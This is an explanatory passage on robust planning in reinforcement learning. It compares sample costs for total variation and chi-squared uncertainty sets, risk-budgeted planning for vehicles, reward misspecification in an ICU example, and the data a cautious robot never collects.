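Robust planning can also change how much data the planner needs. In *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023), the planner draws samples from a simulator of the nominal model and looks for a policy whose robust value is within $\epsilon$ of the best. With separate sets of radius $\sigma$ for each state and action, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the required number of samples is as follows:

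| Problem | Samples |
|---|---|
| Ordinary planning | $\dfrac{\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2}$ |
| Total variation set | $\dfrac{\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\min\Bigl\{\dfrac1{1-\gamma},\dfrac1\sigma\Bigr\}$ |
| Chi-squared set, $\sigma$ near 1 | $\dfrac{\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert}{(1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2}$ |

At $\gamma=0.99$, planning with a total variation set of radius 0.1 requires about a tenth as many samples as ordinary planning, while planning with a chi-squared set of radius 1 requires about 100 times as many. For other chi-squared radii, Shi and colleagues give only upper and lower bounds, which can be far apart. The lower bound grows in proportion to the radius $\sigma$ for very large sets, so the number of samples required has no upper limit.

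A total variation set needs less data because it brings the robust values of states closer together, so errors in the probabilities matter less. Nature can always move $\sigma$ of the probability to the worst state, which limits the gap between the best and worst robust values, just as the fail state limits values in Robust Sparse Sampling. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the gap is at most 9.2 instead of 100.

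A chi-squared set instead magnifies errors in the probabilities of rare events. If an action fails with nominal probability $q$, its worst-case failure probability is $q+\sqrt{\sigma q(1-q)}$. With $\sigma=1$, a nominal probability of 0.0001 becomes 0.010, and one of 0.0004 becomes 0.020. The planner therefore has to distinguish 0.0001 from 0.0004, which takes tens of thousands of samples.

These results concern the best robust value for a fixed radius. A planner with a total variation set reaches its goal sooner because it has a different goal, not because it learns the true system faster. In Dam and colleagues' Frozen Lake tests, the total variation set helped least.

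### When caution means doing nothing

A common objection is that a planner with a very large uncertainty set refuses every useful action. Suppose the robot can also stay at its base for a return of 0, and the slow route also has an unknown crash probability $p'$. With the same loss of 50 for a crash, the slow route's expected return is $6-56p'$, which is negative if $p'$ is above 0.107. Using the exact 95% bound, the robot needs data from 27 crash-free trips on the slow route before it will leave the base, and it cannot collect that data while it stays there. At a large enough radius, actions can have the same worst-case return, which probably explains the drop in CAR-MCTS's returns at the highest assumed slip.

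One way to reduce conservatism is to accept a small, explicit risk. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) limits the probability of a collision within $T$ steps to $b_0+cT$, where the designer chooses $b_0$ and $c$. Giving each new plan a fixed share of the permitted risk does not enforce this limit. Suppose a vehicle is allowed a 1% risk over 1,000 steps and always plans 20 steps ahead, so each plan's proportional share is 0.02%. The vehicle replans after every step, and each plan may place its whole share of the risk on its first step. Over 1,000 steps, the total could reach 20%.

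Huang and colleagues' planner keeps a running risk budget instead. Before each step, it adds up the collision risk along the planned path and the risk of an emergency stop from each point on it. If the total is within the budget, the vehicle takes the step, and the planner deducts the risk of that step and of an emergency stop after it. If no plan is within the budget, the vehicle stops. In a simulated driving test, the planner met the risk limit without staying far below it, while the competing methods either were more cautious or exceeded the limit.

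This reply requires reliable probabilities. Huang and colleagues assume that the models predicting other vehicles are already validated, so their guarantee can fail under the same errors that robust planning guards against. They also count a vehicle as safe once it has stopped, so stopping adds little to the calculated risk, even on a motorway where another vehicle might hit the stopped one.

### Harm that the reward leaves out

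A planner that maximizes worst-case return protects only what the reward measures. If the true penalty for a crash is 100 but the reward uses 50, the fast route is really worth 5.6 at $p=0.04$, and even an ordinary planner should go slow. Enlarging the uncertainty set also leads to the slow route, but for the wrong reason, and it would make the robot more cautious in decisions where the crash penalty plays no part. If the slow route passes a school and the reward ignores pedestrians, a larger set sends the robot past the school more often.

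Grand-Clément and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds in their intensive-care study depend heavily on the reward values, which are notoriously hard to estimate. They assign a reward of 5,000 to a patient who recovers on the ward, 3,800 to one who recovers after an early transfer, and 3,200 to one who recovers after a crisis. A death on the ward scores 600 and a death after an early transfer scores 200. The patient dies in both cases, so the difference reflects the use of ICU resources.

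Robust planning can include uncertain rewards, which Grand-Clément's lecture notes cover along with problems that have several objectives. If the penalty for a crash could be anywhere from 50 to 150, the planner can use 150 as the worst case. This works for a known harm of uncertain size, but not for a harm that nobody has included in the reward.

### Data that a cautious agent never collects

The robot that takes the slow route after 2 crashes in 50 trips learns nothing more about the fast one. If the true crash probability is 0.04, about 225 more trips on the fast route would be expected to bring the exact bound below 1/15. The robot never makes them, so it loses 1.6 per trip indefinitely. Robust dynamic programming does not correct this, because it plans with the same uncertainty set at every future step and assigns no value to data that would shrink the set.

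Suppose the robot will make 10,000 trips, and the fast route's crash probability $p$ is equally likely to be 0.04 or 0.12. For a single trip, the slow route is better on average. But 225 test trips on the fast route would produce about 9 crashes if $p$ is 0.04 and 27 if it is 0.12, which is almost always enough to tell the two apart. Compared with always taking the slow route, testing first and then using the better route gains about 16,000 if $p$ is 0.04 and loses 720 if it is 0.12. A robot with only a few trips left would gain too little from the test to justify the expected loss.

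One remedy is to separate learning from normal operation. During a test period, the robot can plan for the *best* model in the set, under which the fast route is worth 9.6. It can then return to worst-case planning with the new data. If the true model is on its list, RAMCP needs no separate test period, because its policies account for what the agent will learn.

Both remedies accept some real crashes in exchange for information. A delivery firm might limit the damage by testing at low speed or with an empty robot, though such tests may not show how often a loaded robot crashes at full speed. Hospitals have less freedom to experiment. If a hospital sends every patient with a severity score of 5 or more to the ICU whenever a bed is free, it sees how such patients fare on the ward mainly when the ICU is full. Those records may not reflect ordinary days, and leaving some patients on the ward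 to collect better ones would raise ethical questions that the planning model does not address.
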